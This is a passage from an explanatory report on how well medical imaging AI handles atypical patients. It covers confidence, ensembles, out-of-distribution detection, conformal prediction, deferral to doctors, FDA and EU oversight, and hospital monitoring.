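The models' confidence depended mostly on which answer they gave. Gemma 4 12B's confidence averaged 97% when it reported an abnormality, whether or not there was one, and 90.5% when it reported none. Recalibration that keeps the percentages in the same order cannot fix this, because the same answers would still have the highest confidence. Confidence also barely reflected how difficult an image was. Qwen3.6-27B's sensitivity nearly doubled from the smallest lesions to the largest, but its average confidence rose only from 95% to 96%.

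Some of the answers counted as wrong may have been reasonable. The labels came from outlines that experts drew using several types of MRI image, and a lesion may not be visible on the one slice the model received. But Sabbaghziarani and colleagues repeated the search for four models, using only large lesions and normal slices far from any lesion, and still found no threshold that met the 5% limit.

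Confidence is a weak warning of error in task-specific models too. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two chest X-ray models on films from one US hospital and tested them at that hospital, at Stanford and in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the models reported were false. When a true finding was compared with a false one, the true one had the higher confidence only 61% to 69% of the time. Discarding the less confident half of one model's findings in Hanoi lowered the false share from 57% to 42%, which is useful but far from safe. Using heatmap information as well as confidence helped very little.

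### Agreement between several models

An ensemble is a group of models trained separately for the same task. Each model analyses the scan, and the output is the share of models that agree. Disagreement suggests that the scan is difficult or unfamiliar. A hospital can also use an ensemble to check a commercial product, since this requires only the product's answers, not access to its internal workings.

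In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) trained five models to check an FDA-cleared product for detecting bleeding on head CT, and tested this arrangement on 2,919 scans.

| | Product right | Product wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five models agreed with the product | 1,479 | 138 | 8.5% |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 | 35% |

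Disagreement was a useful warning, because the product was wrong roughly four times as often when at least one model disagreed. But in 138 of its 592 errors (23%), all five models made the same mistake. Most of those scans showed either extremely subtle bleeding or something that closely resembled blood.

### Distance from the training data

Distance-based detectors measure how far a scan lies from the scans in the training data. The input is the vector of numbers with which a model represents the scan. Beforehand, developers calculate the average vector μ for each class of training scan, and a matrix Σ that records how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. For a new scan with vector z, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

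distance² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

If the numbers vary independently, the squared distance is the sum of the squared differences from the class average, each measured in standard deviations. A scan that is 3 standard deviations away on one number and 1 on another has a squared distance of 9 + 1 = 10. The detector flags a scan if its distance to the nearest class exceeds a threshold.

A small anomaly can get lost in this sum. With 1,000 independent, normally distributed numbers, the squared distance of a typical scan averages 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 45. A single number 5 standard deviations from its average adds only about 24 to the expected total, well within the normal variation. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) found in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that keeping only the most informative combinations of numbers raised the AUC of such a detector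 by over 10 points on average. But choosing them required examples of the unfamiliar images, and the best choice for one kind of unfamiliar image made the detector worse at finding others.

*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025), the broadest medical comparison, tested 24 detection methods on three models. One classified cells in tissue, one identified surgical instruments, and one distinguished Alzheimer's disease from healthy ageing on brain MRI. The table gives AUCs for detecting images that were unfamiliar but related to the task, such as scans of brains with strokes or tumours for the Alzheimer's model.

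| Method | Cells | Instruments | Brain MRI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence in the top answer | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Distance, using the model's last layer of features | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| Distance, using all layers | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

Low confidence was barely better than chance at identifying unfamiliar images. When the instrument model classified an image as "grasper", its average confidence was 79% for familiar images and 94% for images of robotic instruments from operations on pigs.

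The 0.96 for the last method is less impressive than it looks, because its setup used examples of unfamiliar images and it mainly detected differences in equipment and staining, which affect simple features such as edges and colours. It did much worse on images of a different cell type from the same hospital and scanner. That test is closer to the case of an atypical patient, whose scan usually comes from the same machine as everyone else's.

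Detecting the wrong kind of image is easier than detecting an unusual scan of the right kind. Karimi, Farnia and Bae (2025), in *Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Shifts in Chest X-ray Imaging*, identified side views among frontal chest X-rays with 97.5% accuracy. Such a detector could stop a model from analysing a view it was not built for, but its accuracy on side views is little guide to how well it would find an unusual chest in a frontal view.

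### Conformal prediction and its average guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers. It needs a trained classifier and labelled calibration scans that the classifier did not train on. The simplest version works as follows for 99 calibration scans and a target of 90%.

1. For each calibration scan, calculate a score: 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct label.
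2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 90th. Call it q. With n scans and a permitted error rate α, the position is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
3. For a new scan, put every label with a probability of at least 1 − q into the set.

The guarantee is that

P(the set contains the correct label) ≥ 1 − α

provided that the new scan and the calibration scans are exchangeable, as they would be if someone had drawn them all at random from the same pool. The new scan's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90.

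If q is 0.8, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 20%. For the kidney classifier with probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, the set would contain "two kidneys" and "one kidney". It cannot contain "horseshoe kidney" because that is not one of the classifier's labels.

Even when the right label is on the list, the guarantee holds only on average across patients. Suppose 98% of patients are typical and their sets contain the right answer 92% of the time. Overall coverage is at least 0.98 × 92% = 90.2%, so the system meets its target even if the sets for the other 2% never contain the right answer.

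*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) reports this pattern in photographs of seven skin conditions. The model met its overall target by covering ordinary moles more often than required and every other condition, including melanoma, less often. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) also reports lower coverage in several clinically important groups when overall coverage was on target.

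Calculating a separate q for each label or group would fix this, given enough cases. A 95% target requires at least 19 calibration cases per group, because with 18, q would have to be the 19th of 18 scores. Finding 19 horseshoe kidneys would take about 9,500 scans. With fewer than 19 cases, the only way to keep the guarantee would be to include "horseshoe kidney" in every patient's set, which would give the reader no information. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026), a study of Alzheimer's disease, found that a similar repair restored coverage for most high-risk groups but not for the rarest, which had fewer than 20 calibration cases.

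The guarantee also fails when the patients or equipment change. Mehrtens and colleagues trained a model on tissue from three hospitals, and its coverage fell below target at two others until they recalibrated it with 1,000 images from the new sites. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), which used tabular data, not images, coverage ranged from 84% to nearly 100% in validation and from 12% to 100% after conditions changed.

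For yes-or-no questions, a system can meet its coverage guarantee and still be useless. If it answers "cancer or no cancer" for 90% of patients and gives a single wrong answer for the other 10%, its answers include the correct diagnosis for exactly 90% of patients.

### Learning when to defer to a doctor

The methods described so far estimate whether the model is likely to be wrong. Learned deferral also estimates whether a doctor would do better. A doctor may find the same scan just as hard, in which case deferring takes time without improving the diagnosis.

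The best-known medical example is CoDoC, a system from Google and its collaborators. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes the system in a preprint, which *Nature Medicine* published in revised form in 2023. To set up CoDoC, a hospital needs past cases that include the AI's score, the doctor's opinion and the confirmed diagnosis. CoDoC estimates how often the AI and the doctor are right at each score, smoothing the estimates because cancers are few. For a new patient, it uses only the AI's score to choose between accepting the AI's answer and deferring to a doctor.

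Suppose the past cases include 100 women with cancer and 10,000 without, and the AI would recall everyone whose score lies in a certain range. In that range, doctors would clear 300 healthy women but miss one cancer. Deferring to the doctors would therefore raise specificity by 3 percentage points and lower sensitivity by 1. CoDoC defers if the hospital gives the two measures equal weight, but uses the AI's answer if the hospital gives sensitivity more than three times the weight of specificity.

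On mammograms from 25,856 women in the UK, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than standard double reading, found as many cancers and cut the reading workload by 66%. For tuberculosis on chest X-rays, it reduced false positives by 5–15% when used with three of five commercial products. Dvijotham and colleagues showed that no rule based on the confidence score could have helped significantly with the other two.

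CoDoC treats two mammograms with the same AI score identically, even if one woman has typical breasts and the other has had surgery. If the AI gives an atypical cancer a score that is usually reliable, CoDoC will use the AI's answer and no doctor will see the mammogram.

A simpler rule uses an uncertainty threshold. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a Dutch study of 41,469 past exams, half used to set thresholds and half to test them. The AI decided alone when its uncertainty was low, and two radiologists read the rest. It would have handled 38% of exams alone, with almost no change in recalls or cancers detected. Its AUC was 0.96 on the exams it handled alone and 0.87 on those sent to radiologists, so the uncertainty measure did identify the harder exams.

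Of the cancers that radiologists had found, only one would have been missed because the AI was confident but wrong. That is encouraging, but the test half contained only about 166 screen-detected cancers, so a type that made up 1% of them would have appeared once or twice.

Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a prospective study in which radiologists read only about a third of exams. Cancer detection rose by 15%, and recalls rose by nearly as much. These results are averages, so like those of the Swedish trial, they could hide losses in a small group.

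A system can defer on just part of a scan. *DeferredSeg* (2026) applies deferral to individual pixels, so software that outlines an organ can refer only the uncertain part to an expert. For a horseshoe kidney, that could be the band of tissue in the middle.

### Finding rare diseases in stomach and colon biopsies

In anomaly detection, the developer trains a model on frequent findings and treats anything sufficiently different as an anomaly, so training requires no examples of rare diseases.

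*AI-based Anomaly Detection for Clinical-Grade Histopathological Diagnostics* (Dippel, Prenißl and colleagues, 2024) applied this to biopsies from a Berlin hospital. Ten findings accounted for about 90% of cases, and 56 other diseases, many of them cancers, made up the rest. For their best method, the researchers trained a network to distinguish tiles of common stomach tissue from tiles of other organs, such as prostate, kidney and liver, and did the same for the colon. They hoped that a network that had learned exactly what common stomach tissue looks like would also react to a rare stomach tumour. They scored each slide by averaging its most anomalous 10% of tiles, which made a small tumour less likely to be missed than if they had averaged the whole slide.

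The AUC was 0.95 for the stomach and 0.91 for the colon. At a Munich hospital with a different scanner, it was 0.945 and 0.86. The next table shows how many biopsies with common findings the system could clear at three thresholds in the Berlin data.

| Rare diseases flagged | Stomach biopsies cleared | Colon biopsies cleared | Colon, leaving out two subtle conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 36% | 4% | 22% |
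| 99% | 52% | 5% | 49% |
| 95% | 73% | 38% | 85% |

The two conditions were a harmless brown discolouration and a bacterial infection that usually needs a special stain to diagnose. A laboratory could not exclude them in advance, so 4% is the fairer figure for a system that must flag everything. LMU's *AI in medicine* claims that AI could diagnose a quarter to a third of cases automatically. That is therefore more plausible for the stomach than for the colon.

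A system that flags every rare disease in this dataset could still miss some elsewhere. The dataset had 200 slides with rare findings, and zero misses in 200 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 1.5%. The team also chose these thresholds using the same slides.

This is still some of the best evidence that software can detect diseases it has never trained on. The method would probably also flag stray tissue from another patient. Unlike a filter, a flag discards nothing, so the pathologist can look at the slide and decide whether the tissue is stray or a rare tumour.

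The results may not carry over to other tissues. *Quantitative benchmarking of anomaly detection methods in digital pathology images* warns that performance varies between datasets and recommends using these methods to support a doctor's decision, not as stand-alone systems.

### Would a cautious system flood doctors with alarms?

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 scans are unusual, and a detector has a sensitivity of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%. It flags 80 of the unusual scans and 495 of the 9,900 others, so 14% of its 575 flags are correct. Checking all of them at two minutes each takes about 19 hours.

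Fewer than 80 patients benefit, because doctors would have recognised many of the unusual scans anyway. If doctors recognise 90% unaided, the flags catch the other 8, and finding each one means checking 72 flags, which takes nearly two and a half hours. That time is well spent if the flags reveal missed cancers but not if they reveal harmless extra ribs, and a detector that measures only unusualness cannot distinguish between the two.

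Doctors would recognise 18 of the 20 unflagged unusual scans unaided. If the lack of a flag reassured them and lowered their detection rate by 45%, as in the mammography experiment by Taib and colleagues, they would recognise only about 10. Missing these 8 patients would cancel out the 8 gained.

A department with 20,000 scans a year would get 1,150 flags from this detector, or only about three a day. False flags become a problem when a department runs many detectors or demands near-perfect sensitivity. If ten detectors each had an independent 5% false alarm rate on the same scan, 40% of typical patients would get at least one false flag. To catch every rare colon disease in the Berlin data, the system would have had to flag 96% of the common cases.

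So the objection holds in some settings but not others. Fang and colleagues found that warnings helped mainly where the product was often wrong. When 5% of patients had bleeding, rechecking the product's doubtful alerts could improve the accuracy of its alerts by 38% in relative terms, with a false alarm rate of 0.14%. Rechecking its doubtful all-clears improved accuracy by only 0.41%, with a false alarm rate of 1.4%, because 98% of the all-clears were already correct. But those few errors are missed bleeds, and a hospital might reasonably accept more false alarms to find them.

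### Does a detector share the model's blind spots?

Many detectors use the features or confidence of the model they monitor, and training does not reward that model for learning features that its task does not require. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it pictures of dogs. A distance-based detector using the classifier's features had an AUC of 0.54 for recognising the dogs as unfamiliar. Training had not required the classifier to distinguish cats from dogs, so it represented them in much the same way.

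A kidney model trained only to measure kidney size could represent fused and separate kidneys in much the same way. Large general encoders may have the same problem. *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (2026) reports that chest X-ray encoders can lose information about small lesions, and that testing them on diseases that change the whole chest would not reveal this loss.

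Some detectors also work only if the model has found something. *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation* (2025) describes one that examines the area a model has outlined as a tumour. If the model misses the tumour and outlines nothing, the detector has nothing to examine.

Models trained separately are more likely to make different errors, but separate training does not guarantee this. The five models in the ensemble had different designs and did not use the product's features, yet all five repeated nearly a quarter of its mistakes. They had learned the same task, and some scans are hard. A detector with a different task, such as the one for biopsies, may make more independent errors, but nobody has compared the two approaches on the same atypical patients.

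Rare diseases that look like common ones are harder still. If a lung cancer looks the same as pneumonia on a scan, the image is not unusual, and even a perfect detector of unusual images would not flag it. Evidence of the cancer has to come from outside that image.

### How much patient history should the system use?

That evidence is often an earlier scan. Suppose the man with the hazy patch has a 1% chance of cancer when he first comes in (the figures here are invented), and the patch is still there six weeks later, after antibiotics. If the patch lasts that long in 10% of patients with pneumonia and in all patients with this cancer, the likelihood ratio is 10, and his probability of cancer rises to about 9%. That is enough to justify a CT scan, though neither film looks unusual by itself.

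A patient's history also affects how likely a reported abnormality is to be real. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues recalculated their results for groups with different shares of abnormal slices. When 70% of slices were abnormal, as in their patients with treated brain tumours, 17% of Gemma 4 12B's reports of an abnormality were wrong. If only 10% of slices were abnormal, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, 81% of those reports would be wrong. A system told whether a patient has had a brain tumour could take this into account instead of reporting the same 97% confidence for everyone.

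But history can be wrong, and VLMs may give it too much weight, as GPT-5 did when wrongly prompted to expect atypical anatomy. A request with "pneumonia?" written on it could similarly bias a VLM's reading of the man's first film.

It therefore makes sense to separate facts in the patient's history from suspicions. Operations, implants and earlier images are facts about the body, and software needs them because they affect what a scan should show. The referring doctor's suspected diagnosis is partly a guess, so the software could analyse the image first without it and then with it. If the two answers differ, the reader should get both. If a model were as sensitive to wording as GPT-5 was, its answer would often change for no good reason, so this check would need testing for false alarms.

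A contradiction between the record and the image can be a very useful warning. Suppose that, according to the record, surgeons removed a patient's left lung. The left half of the chest is white on the X-ray, as expected, but the heart has shifted to the right instead of the left. The record may belong to someone else, or fluid may be building up under pressure where the lung used to be. The software can flag the contradiction for a doctor to review without having to determine the cause.

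Software could also ask for missing history. A person who uploads one X-ray to a chatbot may not think to mention an operation from twenty years ago. The question "Have you ever had surgery on your chest?" takes a few seconds to answer, and for a patient with one lung, the answer could be more informative than any confidence score.

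## Oversight: testing, limits on use and monitoring

Developers decide whether a product flags unusual scans or prompts users for past operations, while regulators and hospitals decide how much proof to require. For example, a hypothetical program that outlines kidneys on CT might draw every horseshoe kidney as two separate organs. Someone could notice the fault in the manufacturer's tests, in the regulator's review or after a hospital installs the program.

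### What a 510(k) has to show

To sell the program in the United States, the manufacturer would normally have to send the FDA a premarket notification, known as a 510(k). Sales cannot begin until the FDA finds the program "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on the market (Federal Register notice, 2025).

Equivalence is judged against another product, so a weakness that both share may not count against the new one. If the older kidney program also outlined fused kidneys as two organs, and nobody had tested it on them, the new program could make the same mistake and still be judged equivalent.

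The FDA also sets special controls, which are extra requirements for a particular type of device. For detection aids, the FDA's 2020 order on image analysers requires the manufacturer to show that readers perform better with the device. The test images must include enough patients from "important cohorts" to estimate performance in each, such as people with other diseases and images from different equipment. People with fused kidneys could count as an important cohort, but only if the manufacturer or an FDA reviewer thinks of them. PolicyRisk's *FDA Gives Radiology Detection Software a Regulatory Middle Ground* describes testing and labelling controls for software that both detects and diagnoses.

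### 150,000 scans for one variant

A manufacturer may want to show that its program fails on no more than 1% of horseshoe kidneys. If the true failure rate were exactly 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 cases would be 0.99 to the 300th power, or about 5%. A test with no failures in 300 cases therefore supports, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below about 1%. More generally, when a test finds no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases tested.

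| Atypical cases tested, with no failures | Upper limit on the failure rate | Consecutive scans needed at 1 in 500 | Consecutive scans needed at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 15,000 | 300,000 |
| 60 | 5% | 30,000 | 600,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 150,000 | 3,000,000 |

A hospital that scans 20,000 abdomens a year would take seven and a half years to find 300 horseshoe kidneys. A manufacturer that tested 1,000 consecutive patients should expect to find two, and would have a 14% chance of finding none. Consecutive patients are the right sample for estimating how many false alarms a department will get, but a poor one for finding out what happens to a particular rare group.

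Alternatively, the manufacturer could collect rare cases on purpose. Radiologists usually name a horseshoe kidney in their reports, so a text search of ten years of reports from the same hospital could find up to 400 without anyone rereading the scans. The manufacturer would also need typical scans, since a program that reported a horseshoe kidney in every patient would pass a test made up only of horseshoe kidneys.

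A text search of radiology reports finds only what radiologists recognised. To find lung cancers that resemble pneumonia, the search has to start from biopsy results and work back to the earlier X-rays, including those that radiologists reported as pneumonia.

Three hundred cases of every variant would be far too many to collect. A mixed set needs fewer cases but gives less information about each variant. If a system is tested on six cases of each of 50 variants and never fails, its average failure rate is probably below 1%, but its rate for any one variant could be as high as 39%.

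Finding a bad fault takes far fewer cases than proving there isn't one. If a program fails on half of all horseshoe kidneys, testing it on five of them has a 97% chance of revealing the fault. The hypothetical kidney program would fail on the first. Testing five cases of each of 50 variants would take 250 scans, which a developer could run in an afternoon.

### The petition to skip the review

In October 2025 Harrison.ai, which developed the radiology model that called an apple-shaped object a prosthesis, asked the FDA to let experienced manufacturers skip 510(k) review for new triage, detection and diagnosis software. Under the proposal, a company with one clearance for triage software could launch further triage products without review. A clearance for detection or diagnosis software would cover later products of either kind.

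*Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, by Carey, reports that the company argued the 510(k) process is burdensome and unsuited to software that changes quickly. Manufacturers often sell a version in the United States that covers far fewer findings than their European version. The company's argument has some force for atypical patients, because software that looks for a hundred findings may catch a rare disease that software for one finding would miss.

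In exchange, manufacturers would have accepted new duties after sale. According to the American College of Radiology (2026), these included a plan for monitoring performance, a way for hospitals to export the software's results, and instructions inside the program. Manufacturers could also have supplied the software only to sites that trained their users.

The Federal Register notice lists four factors that the FDA weighs before exempting a type of device. The first is whether the devices have a significant history of misleading claims or inherent risks. The second is whether the characteristics that make them safe and effective are well established. The third is whether users would readily detect a harmful change to the device before it hurt anyone, or whether such a change would not materially raise the risk of a wrong diagnosis. The fourth is whether changes are unlikely to move the device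 into another risk class.

The FDA refused the petition on 1 April 2026, less than three weeks before a 180-day deadline after which the law would have treated it as granted. The agency had received more than 45 comments, most of them opposed. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* quotes the 16-page decision letter at length.

One reason was that a company's success with one product is a poor guide to how it will do with the next. The FDA reviewed every 510(k) it had cleared over several years under one product code for this kind of software, and found that it had put all of them on hold, each time partly because of deficiencies in the performance tests or their results. Many came from manufacturers that already had an authorised product. This is good evidence that experienced manufacturers can still submit inadequate applications. It is weaker evidence that the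 review kept bad software off the market, because the FDA eventually cleared all of these devices and some of the deficiencies may have been gaps in the paperwork.

The FDA also rejected the claim that radiologists would readily notice a harmful change. A patient's true diagnosis may become clear only after the software has contributed to a wrong one. In breast screening, a doctor often can't tell whether the software's mark is correct without a biopsy. This objection is strongest for atypical disease, where the radiologist may make the same mistake as the software.

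Other reasons were more procedural. Manufacturers would have judged for themselves how risky a device was and how much monitoring it needed, and the FDA could not have assessed each plan. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* adds that the agency cited the limits of monitoring after sale. That concern is reasonable given how few AI errors reach MAUDE. According to Al-Faruque (2026) in *This Week at FDA*, the FDA also argued that an exemption would be unlawful and against the public interest.

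Harrison.ai's own experience gives some idea of the delay. The FDA received an application for one of the company's triage products in November 2025 and cleared it 95 days later, while the petition was still pending (FDA, 2026). Preparing the application also takes time, and a company with a hundred findings to clear could face many such reviews.

Because of the refusal, someone outside the company still examines the test data, and clearance still comes with a public summary. The American College of Radiology calls these summaries the main public source on how the devices perform and where they fall short. But the refusal did not add a test on rare anatomy, so the hypothetical kidney program could still pass.

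### Limits on use

Clearance covers a stated intended use. In September 2026 the FDA cleared DeepHealth's Chest XRay, which marks four categories of finding: nodules, consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material), abnormalities in the centre of the chest, and abnormalities of the space around the lungs. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) describes it as one of the first cleared chest X-ray products built on a broadly trained foundation model. Broken ribs are outside the four categories, so a patient whose X-ray has no marks may still have them, however broadly the model was trained.

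A manufacturer can also exclude patients, for example those with metal implants. Under the 2020 order, the labelling of a detection aid must describe when the device may fail, such as on poor-quality images or in certain groups of patients. Software could enforce some of these limits by checking the patient's age or the type of scanner, which hospitals usually store with the image.

An exclusion on the software's label helps only if someone knows that it applies to the patient. Many people with a horseshoe kidney learn of it from a scan, so if the label excluded them, the radiologist would have to make the diagnosis before using the software. Exclusions work better for patients who have had surgery, provided that their records are complete.

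A device's intended-use statement also specifies who may operate it. The American College of Radiology complains that some of these statements are too vague to distinguish doctors trained to interpret scans from other staff. Someone who cannot read the scan independently is unlikely to notice that the program has drawn the wrong number of kidneys.

### Updates agreed in advance

Once the manufacturer learns about the fault, it will want to retrain the program. A significant change to a cleared device normally needs another 510(k), but the manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan that describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

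The FDA recommended such plans to Harrison.ai as another way to achieve some of its aims. They are still uncommon. Of 86 AI devices that the FDA authorised in the second quarter of 2026, 12 had records that mentioned a plan, according to Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026). Another route, the Special 510(k), gives manufacturers a shorter review for certain changes to their own devices. Twelve devices took that route in the same quarter, and their changes included new patient populations. PolicyRisk's *FDA Eases Path for AI Radiology Tools* reports that the FDA has also made a change plan part of the definition of one device type, software that takes measurements from scans.

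A plan could help atypical patients by making it quicker to add their scans to the training data, but it could also allow an update that harms them. Suppose a test set has 490 typical and 10 atypical cancers. The old version finds 441 of the typical cancers and 6 of the atypical ones, while the new version finds 451 and 1. Overall sensitivity rises from 89.4% to 90.4%, so a plan that required only that overall sensitivity not fall would allow the update. The manufacturer could prevent this by keeping a fixed set of atypical cases and withholding any update that does clearly worse on them.

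RSNA (2026), the North American radiology society, wants the FDA to require change plans and to let doctors as well as vendors report problems under them. It also asks for detailed version histories and long-term access to old versions. If the software missed a patient's cancer, a hospital could then rerun the scan on the old version to find out whether an update caused the miss.

### Products that draft whole reports

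A draft report covers far more findings than a detection aid, which makes testing much harder. In *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*, Palmer (2026) quotes Louis Blankemeier, chief executive of the developer Cognita, on testing each possible finding: "We can't do every one." If each finding required 300 positive cases, a product that could report 1,000 findings would need 300,000 cases, not counting tests of whether it described location and severity correctly.

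At least three such products received the FDA's Breakthrough designation in 2026. Cognita's chest X-ray product received it in March and was reportedly the first generative radiology product to do so (Hall, 2026, *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation*). Aidoc's First Read followed in June and Harrison.ai's product in late November. The designation gives a company more regular contact with the FDA and more flexible trial designs.

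Aidoc (2026) states that its designation covers four life-threatening findings, although First Read analyses chest X-rays broadly. It is feasible to test four findings thoroughly, but the rest of the draft, including any statement that the heart is in its normal position, would need separate evidence.

None of the three appears to be on sale in the United States. In June, Palmer reported that the FDA had not authorised any tools of this kind, though some radiology practices were using them in approved research studies. In September, Mesko still found none authorised. Harrison.ai's product was still for investigational use when the company announced its designation. DeepHealth's September clearance covered marking findings, not writing reports.

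Early results come mostly from companies. Harrison.ai reports in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) that a draft cut reporting time by 49% in a pilot study. In a separate internal test of 14 important findings, the draft included an average of 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed.

The second figure doesn't count abnormalities that the radiologist would have found alone but misses because the draft omits them. Suppose that a radiologist working alone finds 90 of 100 abnormalities, and the draft contains 6 of the 10 that the radiologist missed but omits 20 of the 90. If the omissions lower the radiologist's detection rate by 45%, as the missing marks did in the mammography experiment by Taib and colleagues, the radiologist would miss 9 of those 20 and find at most 6 more with the draft's help. The figure of 20 is hypothetical, but a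 trial could measure the actual number and should report it separately for atypical patients.

Saving time may also mean checking less carefully. Hall (2026), in *Diagnostic Imaging's Weekly Scan*, describes research across eight million reports in which drafts made reporting about 20% more efficient for CT and 31% for X-rays. Some of that gain must come from not having to dictate normal findings, but some could come from looking less closely at what the draft describes as normal, which makes it easy to miss a horseshoe kidney in a patient with an unrelated complaint. Eun Kyoung Hong, a Stanford radiologist who has evaluated more than ten of these models, told Palmer that they can still invent findings and are generally weak at measuring findings and locating them precisely.

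The FDA is paying for research on how to check AI-generated reports in bulk. Pennic (2026), in *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation*, describes a contract for Cognita to develop a panel of language models that evaluates these reports, using a million exams. If those were all chest X-rays, they would include about 100 people with situs inversus, enough for a useful test. But the panel would need a trustworthy reference, because if the radiologist's report also missed the finding, a panel that compared the two texts would record agreement. Cognita also makes one of the products this method would evaluate, so someone else should repeat the validation.

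### Europe

In the European Union, organisations called notified bodies, rather than a central agency like the FDA, check most diagnostic software. A notified body reviews the manufacturer's technical documents and quality system. If it issues a certificate, the manufacturer can put the CE mark on the product and sell it throughout the EU. The Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, also requires manufacturers to keep collecting evidence on safety and performance after sale.

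Products can reach patients in Europe before they are cleared in the United States, or with a wider set of findings than the American version. The model underlying DeepHealth's product already analyses more than 2.8 million exams a year through its European version, according to Imaging Technology News. Those exams would show how the model handles rare anatomy only if somebody identified the patients who have it and checked their results. The same applies to the more than 16 million studies that Harrison.ai says it has processed in over 20 countries with no reported serious incidents.

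The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need assessment by a notified body. Training and test data must be suitably representative for the intended purpose, the system must log its operation automatically, and a person must be able to oversee it. Organisations that use such a system must keep its logs for at least six months. In a case like that of the 62-year-old whose cancer was found after four months, any log of the software's output would still be available to check.

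These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The later date is for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Neither the Act nor the device regulation specifically requires a test on rare anatomy.

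### After a hospital installs it

A careful hospital starts with an acceptance test. It runs the software on its own scans without showing doctors the results, compares the output with the final diagnoses, and adjusts the alert threshold if the product allows it. According to RSNA, many practices have found that models do not perform as expected on their patients. A few hundred recent scans can reveal a problem with a scanner or threshold, as in the mammography and hip fracture studies. A sample that size will include at most one or two horseshoe kidneys, so the hospital should add scans of others from its archive.

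Once the software is in daily use, the hospital can log every disagreement between the software's output and the radiologist's report. This would probably reveal the kidney program's error. With 20,000 abdominal scans a year, there would be about 40 where the report mentions a horseshoe kidney but the program drew two separate kidneys. Anyone who sorted the disagreements by the words in the report would see the pattern within months.

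The Aidoc software in the Geneva audit disagreed with the reference diagnosis on 154 of 2,153 scans. At that rate, 20,000 head scans a year would produce about 1,430 disagreements, and reviewing them all at five minutes each would take roughly 120 hours. A hospital could instead review a random sample, plus every case with a serious missed finding.

To find cancers that both the software and the radiologist took for pneumonia, the hospital has to work backwards from later diagnoses, because a log of disagreements won't include them. Each time a biopsy confirms a lung cancer, a computer could retrieve the patient's earlier chest X-rays and the software's stored output, and send a reviewer any X-rays the software didn't mark. The hospital would need stored results it can retrieve, which was one of the conditions Harrison.ai offered in its petition. It would also need the later diagnosis, which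 may be at another hospital.

Drift monitoring tracks changes over time. Each week, the hospital records the share of scans the software flags, the average score, and image properties such as brightness. A sudden jump may mean a scanner update has changed the images. The National Center for Health Research's *NCHR Written Comment on Exempting AI and Computer-Assisted Medical Devices* (2026) cites research showing that even a real decline can be hard to detect.

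Drift monitoring is of little use for atypical patients. A program that has failed on every horseshoe kidney since it was installed produces no change to detect. Ordinary variation would probably hide a new failure too. Suppose that software flags 13.5% of 20,000 head scans a year, or 2,700, and an update makes it miss 40 atypical bleeds a year that it used to find. The number of alerts would fall to 2,660, but chance alone can move it by about 95 in either direction.

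### Registries

The American College of Radiology runs Assess-AI, a registry that combines results from many hospitals and compares a product's performance at each site with national benchmarks. The college also has a recognition programme, ARCH-AI, for practices that use AI safely. In February 2026 the college was preparing a practice standard as a step towards formal accreditation, which would cover how a site tests and monitors its software.

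Combining data from several hospitals helps greatly with rare anatomy. Eight hospitals with 20,000 abdominal scans each would see about 320 horseshoe kidneys in a year, enough for the 1% test, which would take a single hospital seven and a half years. But the registry has to record the variant or extract it from the written reports. The college has recommended reporting results by patient and technical subgroup. If those subgroups were only age, sex and scanner, the 320 patients would be scattered among them, and a failure on horseshoe kidneys would stay hidden.

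Most of the evidence on how many hospitals monitor their software is indirect. The American College of Radiology says many sites use ARCH-AI, but it expects most practices, especially small ones, to rely on the manufacturer's assurances because they may lack the resources to check. In early December 2026, the discussion topics in Hall's weekly summary still included whether private practices can monitor AI effectively at all.

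### Who should bear the cost

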